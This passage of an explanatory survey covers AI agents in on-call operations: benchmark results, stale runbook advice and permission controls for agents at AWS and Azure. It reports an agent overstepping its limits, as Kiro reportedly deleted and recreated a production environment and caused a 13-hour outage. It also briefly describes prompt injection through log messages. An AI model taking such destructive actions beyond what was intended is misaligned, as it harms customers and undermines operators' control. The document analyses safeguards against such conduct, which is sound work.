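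Most live tests present one incident at a time and tell the agent that something needs fixing. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead put agents in charge of an application while faults kept arriving. Each run introduced about 60 faults over an hour, then continued for 30 minutes without new ones. On average, about six faults were active at once, with a peak of 10 or 11.

The mix of faults follows the breakdown of causes in Ghosh and colleagues' study of Microsoft Teams. Some faults come from software changes that pass the usual automated tests, so a rollback or a corrected patch can be the right response. The agent receives only a growing list of alerts and has to work out which share a cause. In the three applications, between 39% and 76% of alerts could have come from more than one active fault.

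For each fault, the test records three results as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The first, *a*, is whether the agent grouped an alert from the fault into a suitable incident. The second, *b*, is whether it named the exact service and the exact item at fault, such as a configuration file. The third, *c*, is whether it repaired the fault while the fault was still active. The total is

score = 100 × average of (*a* + *ab* + *abc*) / 3

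An agent earns credit for a later stage of a fault only if it has completed the earlier ones. Suppose that, out of four faults, the agent completes all three stages for one, only groups the alerts for another, and misses the other two. Its score is 100 × (1 + 1/3 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 33.3. An agent that grouped the alerts correctly for every fault and did nothing else would also score 33.3.

Tian and colleagues tested ten methods, nine of them with two language models each. The table shows a selection. Keep-agent groups alerts with fixed rules and then calls a model once per turn for a diagnosis and a repair plan.

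| Method | Model | Grouped | Located | Repaired | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 |
| Rule-based runbook | None | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 |
| Keep-agent | GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.6% | 31.3% | 1.7% | 31.3 |
| ReAct | Kimi K2.5 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 25.4 |
| Like Keep-agent, but the model groups the alerts | Kimi K2.5 | 42.6% | 39.8% | 0% | 23.5 |
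| OpsMem | GPT-5.6 Luna | 61.3% | 3.4% | 0% | 21.0 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 20.4 |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 14.3 |

The rule-based runbook uses no language model. It groups alerts by the program they name and looks up the response in a table, such as a rollback for an error alert or a restart for a crash. Only Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5 scored higher, and it also groups alerts by rule. When the researchers left the grouping to the model, the score fell from 41.3 to 23.5.

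Almost all the points came from grouping and locating faults. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults. Only Keep-agent completed all three stages for any fault, once with Kimi K2.5 and twice with GPT-5.6 Luna.

A system can score well on one diagnosis test and badly on another. OpsMem named the exact root cause in 78.3% of the Huawei incidents described earlier but located at most 3.4% of the faults in SRE-Marathon. The tests differ in many ways, including the model used and the time available. SRE-Marathon also requires exact names, so a diagnosis that describes the right cause in other words scores zero for location.

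Small differences in score between methods mean little, since ReAct scored 20.1, 7.3 and 17.0 on three schedules of faults in the same application. Tian and colleagues also measured how many user requests failed or were slow, compared with a run without an agent. With Kimi K2.5, an agent that never changed anything did 7% better than that run, and OpsMem, which made only five changes in three runs, did 24% worse. The measure evidently varies a good deal by chance, so it can't be used to tell reliably which agents helped users.

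### What could reconcile the two results

Four differences between the two live tests could explain why one produced a perfect score and the other almost no repairs.

#### Stronger models

Tian and colleagues chose Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna to keep each run below $8, and they note that neither is among the most capable models. Devin reached 100% with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. But the choice of models can't fully explain the low scores in SRE-Marathon, because Kimi K2.5 repaired at most 2.3% of the failures there with any of the nine agents, compared with 40.4% in SREGym when it ran in Stratus.

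#### Time

SRE-Marathon starts the agent every two minutes and stops each run after 110 seconds. The test software removes each fault after 4 to 12 minutes, and a repair counts only if the agent finishes it by then. In SREGym, where agents had up to 30 minutes, the average time to mitigation ranged from about 6 minutes for Codex to 22 minutes for Stratus with Kimi K2.5. Many of those repairs would have come too late in SRE-Marathon.

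Two cases with the same type of fault show how little time an agent has to earn credit for a repair. In both, a service needed a rollback after receiving a bad software version. Keep-agent rolled it back three minutes after the fault began, and the service recovered within another five minutes. If the fault had lasted only seven minutes, the same response might have earned no credit for the repair. Claude Code identified the affected service but first tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the system rejected. It rolled the service back two minutes before the fault ended, too late for the service to recover.

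#### Overlapping faults

When several faults occur at once, it is harder to tell which alerts belong together and whether a fix has worked. As the number of faults grew, most agents wrote many more incident reports but took few additional actions. ReAct's reports rose from about 4 to 36 per turn. Of the 46 changes ReAct made with Kimi K2.5, 44 affected services with an active fault that it never repaired. Tian and colleagues conclude that agents usually reach the right service but apply the wrong remedy, though some remedies may have been right but applied too late.

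ReAct with Kimi K2.5 repaired 50% of the faults in shorter runs with five faults and 18.3% in shorter runs with ten, compared with 0.6% in the full runs. This is consistent with overlap being the main obstacle, but the faults in the shorter runs also stayed active until the end, which gave the agent much more time for each one.

#### The choice of faults

SREGym-Lite may consist mostly of faults that current models find easy. SRE-Marathon draws on a catalogue of 700 faults, including defects hidden in plausible software changes. It schedules faults to stress-test agents and doesn't claim that six simultaneous faults are normal. SREGym is closer to the conditions at a company that usually has one outage at a time, although a large outage can cause the kind of confusion that SRE-Marathon creates.

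#### The comparison that would decide

The most informative experiment would run one strong agent, such as Devin Oncall with GPT-6 Astra, on SRE-Marathon's existing schedule. If it repaired most of the faults, the weaker models were the main reason for the low scores. If it did not, the researchers could change one condition at a time:

| Change to SRE-Marathon | What a large rise in repairs would mean |
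|---|---|
| Leave each fault active until the agent repairs it, and keep the overlap | The agent lacked time |
| Introduce the same faults one at a time, and keep the 4 to 12 minutes | The agent couldn't separate overlapping faults |
| Make both changes | Time and overlap each mattered, if neither change alone had much effect |

If repairs stayed rare even with both changes, the likely obstacle would be the faults themselves, and the perfect score would apply mainly to the kinds of fault in SREGym-Lite. Running the same agent on all 90 SREGym problems, with noise, would test this directly. The 13 unfamiliar problems would matter most, because an agent that could repair only familiar faults would do much worse on them.

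## Staleness: advice that used to be right

*Stale advice* is a recommendation that was right for an earlier state of the system but is wrong now. StepFly's results show little about how an agent handles outdated instructions, because engineers revised its runbooks before the test. In daily use, a recommender also reads pages and tickets that nobody has checked for years.

The argument for reusing a past fix assumes that the incident has recurred, that it has the same cause as before, that the ticket correctly records what worked, and that the system has not changed in a way that makes the old fix wrong. Advice can be stale even when the first three assumptions hold.

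| Problem | Example at the shop | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Stale advice | A command starts a cache node in a group of machines that checkout no longer uses | Noticing that the system has changed |
| Advice that was always wrong | The flash sale ticket credits extra servers that may never have helped | Checking at the time whether the fix worked |
| Novel incident | No ticket or runbook covers the fault | Abstaining and investigating from live evidence |

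Developers often guard against invented answers by having a recommender cite its source and then checking that the source supports the answer. Stale advice passes this check because its source does support it and was accurate when written. The error shows up only in a comparison with the current system. A second model that reads the same page is unlikely to detect it. Agreement among sources doesn't help either, since ten tickets from before a change will all contain the old fix.

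*Mind the Gap* (Masoero, 2026) gives a rough idea of how common stale documentation is. Agents at Amazon answered support questions about a service for A/B tests (experiments that compare versions of a product) and looked for gaps in its documentation. They found 92 gaps in 43 days. More than 90% were topics that no page covered. The rest, at most nine, were stale pages, contradictions, vague passages or broken links. Masoero expects more staleness in services whose configuration changes quickly. The count of stale pages may also be too low, because most of the gaps were found through support tickets, and a user who gets an answer from an outdated page may never file one.

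### The outdated wiki at Amazon

Stale advice played a part in one of several outages at Amazon's online shop in early March 2026, though the company has published few details. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* puts the reported losses at 120,000 orders for that outage and 6.3 million for another on 5 March. The 5 March outage lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts. At the time, Amazon blamed it on "a software code deployment".

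Amazon's retail technology staff discussed the outages at their weekly meeting on 10 March. The Financial Times had obtained internal emails and a briefing document. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), an article in Fortune, relays the newspaper's report that Amazon had seen a "trend of incidents" over several months, with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. A second Fortune article, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), adds that the newspaper counted four severe incidents in one week. It also says the newspaper had seen two versions of the document, and that someone had deleted the reference to generative AI from the later one.

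Amazon then said in a published correction that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. In that incident, Amazon said, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

| Question | Financial Times, as relayed by Fortune | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| How far was AI involved? | AI-assisted changes were a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025 | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
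| Were the outages connected? | They were part of a trend | They were separate and unrelated |
| Did Amazon add approvals for AI-assisted changes? | Yes, senior engineers would have to approve those by junior and mid-level colleagues | No |

Part of the disagreement may be about wording. An engineer who takes advice from an AI tool and then changes a setting by hand has made an AI-assisted change without using any AI-written code. Canadian Occupational Safety also describes 90 days of stricter reviews and extra approvals for about 335 critical retail systems. That is compatible with Amazon's denial if the approvals apply to every change, whether or not an engineer used AI. But the two accounts conflict on whether AI tools contributed to one outage or several.

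Amazon's correction doesn't identify the outage that followed from the outdated wiki, so the 6.3 million lost orders can't be attributed to the wiki. Amazon also left out what the page described, how long it had been out of date, what the engineer did and why the engineer trusted the tool. The word "inferred" suggests that the tool drew a conclusion of its own, so the page may not have contained the bad instruction. The kind of tool is also unclear, because Roytburg quotes the statement with "an agent" where Amazon's page has "an AI tool". This case is separate from the cloud outage in which Kiro deleted an environment.

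Amazon says the cause was unrelated to AI and blames a user error that its systems allowed to spread too far. An engineer could have read the same wiki and made the same mistake. But a wiki page often has signs of its age, such as the date of its last edit or a screenshot of an old menu, and a tool that passes on only the advice leaves them out.

### How records fall behind the system

Advice most obviously goes stale when code or configuration changes. Masoero gives the example of a page that still shows an old threshold after someone has changed it in the code. Such a page is dangerous because the old number looks as plausible as the new one.

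Advice that uses a service's old name usually does less harm, because the command fails at once unless the name now belongs to something else. If the shop renamed its payment service and gave the old name to a new refund service, an old instruction to restart the payment service would interrupt refunds. When a service moves to another team, a system relying on old tickets sends incidents to the former owner, as happened in Azure after reorganisations.

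A team can also write a new runbook and leave the old one searchable. Search ranks pages by how well their text matches the incident, so the old page may rank higher if the alert still uses the old names. D'Antonio and Xie acknowledge this kind of risk, but they built nothing to remove obsolete advice from the growing documentation at Amazon Web Services. Some participants in their study suggested having the agent regularly compare the runbooks with how the system currently behaves.

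Automatically generated runbooks can make old advice look new. *FixItFlow* (2026), which generates runbooks from past incidents, lists outdated commands among the common defects of existing runbooks. A runbook generated today from last year's tickets may carry today's date but still contain last year's commands.

### Wrong lessons in an agent's memory

An agent that learns from its own work can also store bad advice without anyone writing a document. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes an agent that investigates alarms for the service behind Kiro. Each ticket gets its own session, and information passes between sessions in three main ways:

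- When an engineer corrects the agent, the system stores the correction and adds it to every later session.
- The system condenses closed tickets into an archive, which later sessions search first.
- After an unfamiliar incident, the agent drafts a new playbook or a change to an old one, and engineers review it. The library has 107 playbooks.

The software that captured lessons used to accept whatever text was waiting. If a session ended early, that text could be raw ticket comments, which later sessions treated as lessons. The team now rejects entries that lack the required structure, and a nightly job prunes the collection.

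A raw comment may be a wrong guess, or it may be correct but useful only briefly. "Send all traffic to the second site" can be good advice for an hour and harmful the next day, so it quickly goes stale if stored as a permanent lesson. A bad wiki page does harm only when someone finds it, but a bad lesson that the system adds to every session can affect unrelated incidents.

Checking an entry's structure keeps out raw comments, but a false lesson in the right format still passes, so someone has to judge the content, including how long it will stay true. In one investigation, the Kiro agent found that 96.5% of errors came from two of the isolated groups of servers that run the service. A note that those two groups were faulty would be out of date as soon as someone fixed the underlying problem. Comparing groups stays useful for longer, and the team's playbook on rate limits now includes a step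 for it.

A bad lesson can also reinforce itself. If it leads the agent to a wrong diagnosis and an engineer closes the ticket without correcting it, the archive then contains a past incident that seems to confirm the lesson. D'Antonio and Xie advise keeping an agent away from its own earlier feedback, which would prevent this but would also stop the agent from learning from investigations that went well. Kiro's team chose to let its agent learn and have engineers curate the results.

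### Remedies and their costs

#### Discounting by age

The cheapest remedy is to trust old records less. Suppose that changes which would make an instruction wrong occur at random, once every *m* days on average. The chance that the instruction still holds after *t* days is then

*e*^(−*t*/*m*)

If *m* is 300 days, the chance that a fix is still valid is 90% after a month, 45% after eight months and 30% after a year. An exponential discount is therefore reasonable if age is the only information the system has. RCACopilot's discount is also exponential but far steeper, because it reflects how soon incidents recur in one service rather than how long their fixes remain valid.

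Instructions go stale at different rates. "Replace the missing cache node" may stay right for ten years, while a command that contains a machine's address can be wrong next week. Applying a single discount for age to all of them therefore keeps some bad commands and ranks good advice about rare incidents too low.

#### Owners and expiry dates

A company can give each runbook an owner and a date by which the owner must confirm that it still works. If each runbook is affected by a breaking change every 300 days on average, and reviews catch every error, a yearly review would leave 42% of runbooks stale at a typical moment, and a quarterly review would leave 14%.

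At 15 minutes each, reviewing Microsoft's more than 50,000 runbooks once would take more than 12,500 hours, and quarterly reviews would occupy about 25 engineers full time. A company could save much of that time by reviewing only the runbooks that engineers use often or that could do serious damage.

Reviews also compete with incidents for engineers' time. In the second phase of the study by D'Antonio and Xie, the team made two documentation changes during two busy weeks, which had 48 tickets in total, and 19 changes during the other seven weeks, which had 107 tickets. One of the quieter weeks had no changes, so workload wasn't the only factor. An owner in a hurry may also confirm a page without trying its commands, which is worse than letting it expire because the page then looks freshly checked.

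Hiding an expired runbook could leave an operator with no instructions during an overnight outage. Showing it with a warning is safer, provided the recommender passes the warning on to the operator.

#### Links from documents to code

A scheduled review can come months after the change that made a page wrong. Masoero describes a system that runs when an engineer merges a change into one of 18 watched code packages. A program looks up the package in a file that lists 21 documents and the packages each one describes, and a language model then judges whether the change has made any of the linked documents stale.

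This program found nothing in 43 days, which may mean only that there was little to find. It can't detect changes in packages outside the list, and it isn't designed to find missing pages, which were by far the most common gap in that service. Engineers have to keep the list up to date, and some changes, such as a reorganisation or a manually adjusted limit, never pass through the watched code.

Most of the gaps with a recorded source were found by comparing the agents' answers with what engineers had told users. In one case, a user's analysis job had disappeared. The agent suggested, based on the documentation, that the job might be hidden or that an automated one had replaced it. The engineer knew that a scheduled patch had reset the machine and that the restarted job faced an undocumented time limit. Such comparisons can also expose stale pages, but only after someone has asked a question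 and received a wrong answer.

An agent can draft a correction in under five minutes, but a person must approve it. Masoero did not measure how long the reviews took, so it is unclear whether the system saves work overall. The team also marked most gaps as fixed in one batch at the end of the 43 days, so some known gaps could have stayed open for weeks. The corrections did help. When the agent answered 35 of the original tickets again, judges who didn't know which answer was newer preferred the new one in 25 cases. New questions on the same topics would be a harder test.

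#### Checking preconditions against the live system

An instruction's *preconditions* are the facts about the system that must be true for the instruction to work. If a runbook states them, software can check them just before recommending the instruction.

Suppose three months after the 02:10 outage, the shop moves its checkout cache from one group of machines, A, to another, B. Group A stays in service for old sales reports. Ten days after the move, a node in group B fails, and checkout errors rise to 12% again. The command that ended the first outage is still in the runbook, and it starts a new node in group A. The command runs without an error and the new node is healthy, but checkout no longer uses group A, so the outage continues after the operator has waited ten minutes as instructed.

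Giving older instructions less weight would not prevent this. Someone corrected a phone number in the runbook three days ago, so a system that dates instructions by the runbook's last edit treats the command as three days old. The table assumes that an instruction's weight halves every 90 days. The table also includes an older instruction from another page, which the operator may need if retries are overloading the database.

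| Instruction | Last edited | Weight after discount | Result of a live check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a new cache node in group A | 3 days ago | 0.98 | Checkout uses group B, so withhold the command |
| Limit retries with the apps' retry setting | 14 months ago | 0.04 | The apps still use this setting, so the instruction can stand |

The discount strongly favours the instruction that no longer works. Dating each instruction separately would not solve the problem. A cache command from the day before the move would have a weight of 0.92, and one from the day after it 0.93, although only the second is right. Whether an instruction still works depends on whether the system has changed since it was written, and age is only a rough guide to that.

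For the live check, the runbook's author records next to the command that checkout must be using group A. The software reads the current group's name from the running checkout service. If it is not group A, the software withholds the command and tells the operator to call the storage team. The check is read-only and takes seconds.

The main drawback is that someone has to write down each precondition, which nobody at the shop had done for the rollback. Checks can also go stale. If a team renames the setting that holds the group's name, the software will find nothing to compare. It should then treat the precondition as unconfirmed and ask a person, even though this will sometimes hold back a good instruction.

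#### Testing on later incidents

A company can measure how much staleness hurts a recommender by testing it only on incidents that happened after its training data ends. Many tests instead split past incidents at random. At the shop, a random split would put some tickets from after the cache move into the training data, so the recommender would already have information about group B when tested on an incident from the same week. On the night of the first failure after the move, it would have no such tickets.

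The tester also needs each runbook page as it stood when the incident began, because a version that engineers corrected afterward gives away the answer. D'Antonio and Xie recommend keeping runbooks in a code repository, which preserves every earlier version.

In Xpert's pilot, the system's queries were identical to the engineers' much less often when it did not keep adding new tickets, which suggests that staleness can have a large effect. DeepTriage was tested on later incidents, but only from the next three days, which leaves little time for teams or services to change.

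A longer test keeps the newest tickets, which are often the most useful, out of the training data until the test is over. The test period may also happen to contain no major change, in which case the score will be too high. Reporting accuracy separately for each week after the training data ends is more informative. If accuracy fell from 80% in the first week to 60% in the twelfth, the company could use that decline to decide how often to retrain.

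## Permission: what deployed systems may do without approval

By 02:15, a good recommender could have detected that the shop's cache node is missing. It could then replace the node immediately or request the operator's approval first. The shop has to choose between these options before any outage, when it sets up the recommender's access. The choice affects how long customers wait for a fix and how much damage a wrong fix can do.

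### Five steps of autonomy

How autonomous a system is depends on who decides and who acts.

| Step | What the system does | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Gathers evidence and leaves the decision to a person | Posts that a cache node vanished at 02:08 |
| Recommend | Proposes an action for a person to carry out | Suggests replacing the node and limiting retries |
| Prepare | Fills in the action and carries it out once a person approves | Shows the finished command with an "Approve" button |
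| Act within limits | Carries out some actions alone and asks about the rest | Starts one new cache node, but asks before limiting retries |
| Act freely | Carries out whatever it chooses and reports afterwards | Might also roll back the payment release or restart the database |

One system can have different levels of permission for different actions. For example, an agent might restart a test server without approval but only recommend changes to the payment service.

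*Let the agent answer the page first* (2026), a tianpan.co blog post on introducing on-call agents gradually, points out that an agent with read-only access can still give a wrong account of the incident, which may lead an operator to roll back the wrong release. The post therefore recommends that every claim carry a link that an engineer can check within thirty seconds.

An agent can also make an important decision without changing anything. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that watches alerts about the company's build system, which tests and assembles new software. The agent follows written criteria to decide whether to page the engineer or let the alert wait until morning. If it wrongly lets an alert wait, the outage continues overnight, and limiting the agent's access would not prevent this.

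### Permission and approval

A system may have permission to take an action but still need approval before taking it. Microsoft's *Run modes* applies this distinction to Azure SRE Agent, an on-call agent for Microsoft's cloud. In Review mode the agent asks before it changes anything, and in Autonomous mode it makes the change and reports it. The table shows what happens when the agent has a change to make.

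| Does the agent have permission? | Review mode | Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Asks for consent, then makes the change | Makes the change at once |
| No | Asks for consent, then for temporary use of a user's access | Asks for temporary use of a user's access |

An agent that lacks permission for an action asks to borrow a user's access, so what it can do is limited by the access of whoever agrees. If the shop gave its agent read-only access but the operator could delete databases, the agent might be able to delete one with the operator's consent.

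### The Cost Explorer outage

Overly broad access contributed to a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The outage affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) places it in mid-December, in one region of mainland China.

Four people familiar with an AWS outage told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Kiro reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage lasted 13 hours. Employees also told the newspaper that this was at least the second disruption in recent months involving the company's AI tools. One senior employee called the outages small but "entirely foreseeable".

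Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It calls the event extremely limited, because it affected one service in one of 39 regions and no customer contacted the company about it. It also calls the report of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". Engadget quotes Amazon as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

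The two accounts conflict mainly over the second event. About the first, the newspaper's sources describe what Kiro did, and Amazon explains why Kiro had been able to do it. Amazon's published statement doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment.

Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the environment by hand. But companies often give engineers wide access because they trust them not to use most of it. An agent with the same access may not know which commands an engineer would hesitate to run.

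It is still unclear whether Kiro requested approval before the deletion. If it did and the engineer agreed, the approval step failed to prevent the deletion. If it didn't, its default approval setting was off or didn't apply. A stricter default would help only in the second case.

Amazon has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems, the live systems that customers use. The review makes it harder for one engineer to hold more access than intended, but the reviewer may never see the commands that an agent later runs with that access.

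### Ways to limit an agent

#### Read-only credentials

An agent with read-only credentials can't delete an environment, whatever it concludes. AWS applies this limit to code that its on-call product, AWS DevOps Agent, writes during an investigation. According to AWS's *What's new* (2026), the code runs on an isolated virtual machine used only for that investigation, and only read-only commands can reach the customer's systems.

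Read-only access also protects against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as a log message. In June 2026, the only changes the AWS agent could make were to open tickets and support cases, and AWS listed this limit among its safeguards against prompt injection. Since August, customers have been able to let the agent make other changes. Those who do so lose part of that safeguard and depend more on approval and narrow credentials.

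Read-only access can also do harm. At the shop, a large query would slow down an already struggling database. An agent can also copy private data into its reports, and AWS warns that its agent doesn't remove personal information from summaries.

#### Lists of allowed actions

An agent that makes changes can have a list of the actions it may take. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)* (Takayama, 2026) describes a test of AWS's list in August 2026. Takayama, an engineer, deleted a firewall rule so that an application couldn't reach its database. The agent investigated and produced a plan that included restoring the rule. Takayama had given it the access to do this, but the action wasn't on AWS's list, so the agent couldn't carry it out.

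In the second test, the application had lost a network route. Adding a route was on the list, so the agent asked for approval, Takayama clicked a button, and the application recovered. The list blocked one sound repair and allowed another because it sorts actions by type, regardless of the situation.

AWS also rules out some actions completely. Takayama reports from the documentation that the agent will not delete resources such as databases, even if its access allows this and an operator approves. It will not change the boundaries on its own permissions or start a service with a role that could indirectly expand its access. The ban on deletion would have stopped an agent from doing what Kiro reportedly did.

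Azure customers can write rules that allow a tool, forbid it or require the agent to ask for approval. However, Microsoft's *Tool access policies* explains that an administrator can add a small program, called a hook, that overrides these rules, including a general ban. The system logs every override.

#### A second reviewer

A second agent can check the first one's work before anything changes. *Stories from the Factory Floor* (Salem, 2026) describes how LaunchDarkly, a software company, does this with three agents. The first investigates an alert and writes a repair plan. The second compares the plan with the original evidence, then approves the plan, rewrites it or passes the problem to a person. The third turns an approved plan into a code change.

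According to Salem, the second agent catches overconfident plans. Such a reviewer catches fewer errors if it tends to make the same ones as the first agent. Suppose 20% of plans are wrong. If the reviewer catches 70% of those, 6% of all plans are wrong and still get through. If it catches only 20% because it makes the same mistakes as the first agent, the share rises to 16%.

Different models may be less likely to share mistakes. The Amazon team that runs the service behind Kiro sends ambiguous questions to models from three providers at once. Somarouthu says the team treats disagreement among them as a reason to gather more evidence. Agreement is less informative because all three may have read the same misleading log.

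#### Limits on the effect of one action

A permitted action can still do great damage if it applies to too many machines. In 2017, a removal command that was too broad started an outage of S3, Amazon's storage service. According to tianpan.co, Amazon concluded that it should limit what any one command can do.

When an operator approves a change, AWS DevOps Agent receives temporary credentials that work only for that operation and the resources it affects. AWS's *Document history* (2026) also describes a newer feature, added on 2 December, that runs a repair plan one stage at a time and lets the operator stop it or roll back its changes.

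Limiting the size of each action doesn't limit how often an agent can repeat it. If the shop's agent may restart only one payment machine at a time, and it restarts a different one every minute, it will have restarted all ten after ten minutes. The shop would also need to limit how many restarts the agent can make in an hour.

Salem found that when agents respond to alerts, five copies of one error could lead to five nearly identical plans and code changes. LaunchDarkly's software now labels each failure using details that stay the same, such as the service and the main error message. Before starting, the agents look for existing work with the same label. They also distinguish a repair that a person rejected from one that nobody has looked at yet, because otherwise they might ignore a failure that was still waiting for help.

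#### Logs

Logs help engineers reverse a bad action and find out who allowed it, but they can't prevent one. The AWS agent records each step of its reasoning in a journal that it can't alter afterwards, so an attacker who takes control of the agent can't use the agent to hide what happened. Each change also appears in the customer's log under the name of the operator who approved it.

At LaunchDarkly, a person had to authorise the agents' connection to GitHub, where the company keeps its code, so the agents' code changes appear under that person's name. An engineer reading the history during an outage could mistake an agent's change for that person's work and ask them about it.

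#### Mathematical proof

On 1 December 2026, AWS announced Greenlight, a service meant to reduce the need for constant approval. Wheatley (2026) explains in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that a company writes rules for its agents, and the software uses mathematical logic to prove that the agents will stay within them. Unlike ordinary tests, which cover only the situations someone has tried, a proof covers every situation the rules describe.

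Proof that an agent will never break a rule doesn't show that the actions it is permitted to take are the right ones. The shop could have proof that its agent will never delete a database, and the agent could still roll back a harmless payment release. Someone also has to think of the rule in the first place. Before the Cost Explorer outage, a team might have forbidden deleting customer data without thinking to forbid deleting the environment.

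### The defaults at AWS and Azure

Default settings matter because many customers keep them. The table combines AWS's documentation from August to December 2026 with Microsoft's pages on its agent. AWS calls its product AWS Ops Agent in its newest pages.

| | AWS DevOps Agent | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Can it make changes after a standard setup? | No, the customer first has to register a role for changes and switch the feature on | That depends on the access level the customer picks: "Reader" has to borrow a user's access, and "Privileged" has its own |
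| Does it ask first during an incident? | Yes, before every change | Yes, unless the customer switches to Autonomous mode |
| Who can approve? | An operator, whose name goes into the log | Only an administrator of the agent |
| What can it do? | Actions on AWS's list, and no deletions | Anything that Azure's command-line tool can do, subject to the customer's rules |

Azure SRE Agent and the AWS product both request approval before changing anything in an incident. The main difference is that Azure customers can remove this step, whereas the rules AWS published in August require approval each time. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes the Azure agent's access levels, and its *Execute mitigations* describes the range of actions.

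An Azure customer has to change two settings to remove the approval requirement. A global setting, which starts at Review, caps the autonomy of the whole agent. Within that cap, the customer chooses a mode for each type of incident and each scheduled task. Scheduled tasks start in Autonomous mode, but the cap keeps them in Review until someone raises it. A customer who raises the cap for one type of incident may therefore unintentionally let scheduled tasks run without approval too.

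Review mode may also not require approval for every action. In a June 2026 version of its page, Microsoft describes approval as applying to operations on Azure infrastructure, while other actions can proceed according to the customer's plan for that kind of incident.

Requiring an administrator's approval could cause delays at night. In an example in Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, the agent has drafted a repair but can't carry it out until a manager with administrator rights agrees. If the shop's operator were not an administrator, the agent would have to wait while the operator woke one.

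#### When to stop asking

Microsoft advises customers to start in Review mode and watch the agent for two to four weeks. They can then switch a type of incident to Autonomous mode if they consistently approve what the agent proposes. Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents in general.

Four weeks is a short trial for most types of incident. For a type that occurs twice a week, the customer will see eight proposals. Even if all eight were right, the agent's true success rate could plausibly be as low as 63%. The customer would also be counting approvals, and an operator can approve a fix that turns out to be wrong.

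As with abstention, the right threshold depends on how much time a mistake would waste. Suppose approval takes six minutes and the operator catches every wrong proposal, though real operators may not. If rejecting a wrong rollback saves 20 minutes, approval saves time overall only when more than 30% of proposed rollbacks are wrong. For a rebuild of the environment that could waste 13 hours, the threshold is 1 in 130. The shop could therefore let an agent roll back some releases without approval long before letting it rebuild the environment that way.

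### What companies report from live use

Four companies' systems illustrate how far agents go in practice. The accounts come from the companies' own engineers or, for AngelList, from the vendor.

| Where | Who reports it | What the agent does | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Kiro service | An engineer on the team | Investigates and recommends, and increasingly drafts repairs for review | Median investigation of 13.6 minutes |
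| Anthropic's build system | An engineer on the team | Investigates, and prepares code changes for review | First analysis after a median of 14 minutes |
| LaunchDarkly | An engineer on the team | Takes an alert as far as a code change that is ready for review | No outcome figures |
| AngelList, an investment platform | Cognition, which sells the agent | Handles some incidents alone | Half of incidents handled from start to finish |

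#### Amazon's Kiro team

The agent at the Kiro service runs on Kiro itself, the tool involved in the Cost Explorer outage, but with much narrower access. It gets read-only credentials for each session by default, and only people can resolve a ticket or change its severity. The agent runs about 250 investigations a month, and Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of its tool calls only read data.

In one of these, an alarm went off at 02:33 on a Sunday because a model's answers were stopping midway. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. It had narrowed the cause to a software bug or a capacity shortage, and it recommended a next step. The on-call engineer still had to choose between the two explanations.

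The 96.9% is a good measure of how much of the work is safe to automate, but it doesn't measure the remaining risk. An investigation with 200 tool calls would include about six that do more than read. If one of those could delete an environment, the investigation would be risky even though the other 194 calls only read. The team therefore puts the calls that do more than read behind separate checks.

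#### Anthropic's build team

Anthropic's agent responds when the company's build system fails. In one case, about 44 tests had stopped running. The agent found that they had disappeared when someone turned on a feature flag (a switch that enables part of a program) and that turning the flag off again would be safe. A person turned it off, and three minutes later the agent confirmed that errors were back to normal.

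Repairs are usually code changes that the on-call engineer reviews, merges and deploys. But the engineer who built the system also runs a second agent that releases new features gradually. It starts with a small share of traffic, watches for problems, and automatically raises or lowers that share, so an early mistake affects few users. But the agent uses the engineer's own permissions, the same arrangement that went wrong in the Cost Explorer outage.

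#### LaunchDarkly

LaunchDarkly's agents work without routine help until a code change is ready, then ask the on-call engineer to review it. They can change only the repositories on a list, and they stop if a plan needs any other. They put ambiguous or unsafe repairs in a queue, with a note on what a person should check. Some failed tests also go to a person because the alert contains too little evidence and the agents can't yet open the screenshots and traces.

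#### Devin Oncall at AngelList

The largest claim of autonomy comes from Cognition. Rachleff and colleagues say that Devin Oncall handled 50% of AngelList's incidents from start to finish on its own, and found the correct root cause 3.5 times as often as Sky, the company's earlier in-house tool. Devin can't have been right more than 100% of the time, so if both tools faced similar incidents, Sky was right at most 29% of the time. With a baseline that low, we can infer little about Devin's own accuracy from the improvement.

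The definition of "handled" also matters a lot. Dismissing a false alarm is much easier than ending an outage, and false alarms are common. If 40% of a company's incidents were false alarms and an agent correctly closed all of them, it would need to resolve only one in six of the real ones to handle 50% of all incidents.

At Reducto, another Cognition customer, Devin may do more without approval than most of these systems. It is the first to handle most engineering alerts, and it often fixes medium-severity problems or tests a code change before paging an engineer.

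### Whether agents shorten outages

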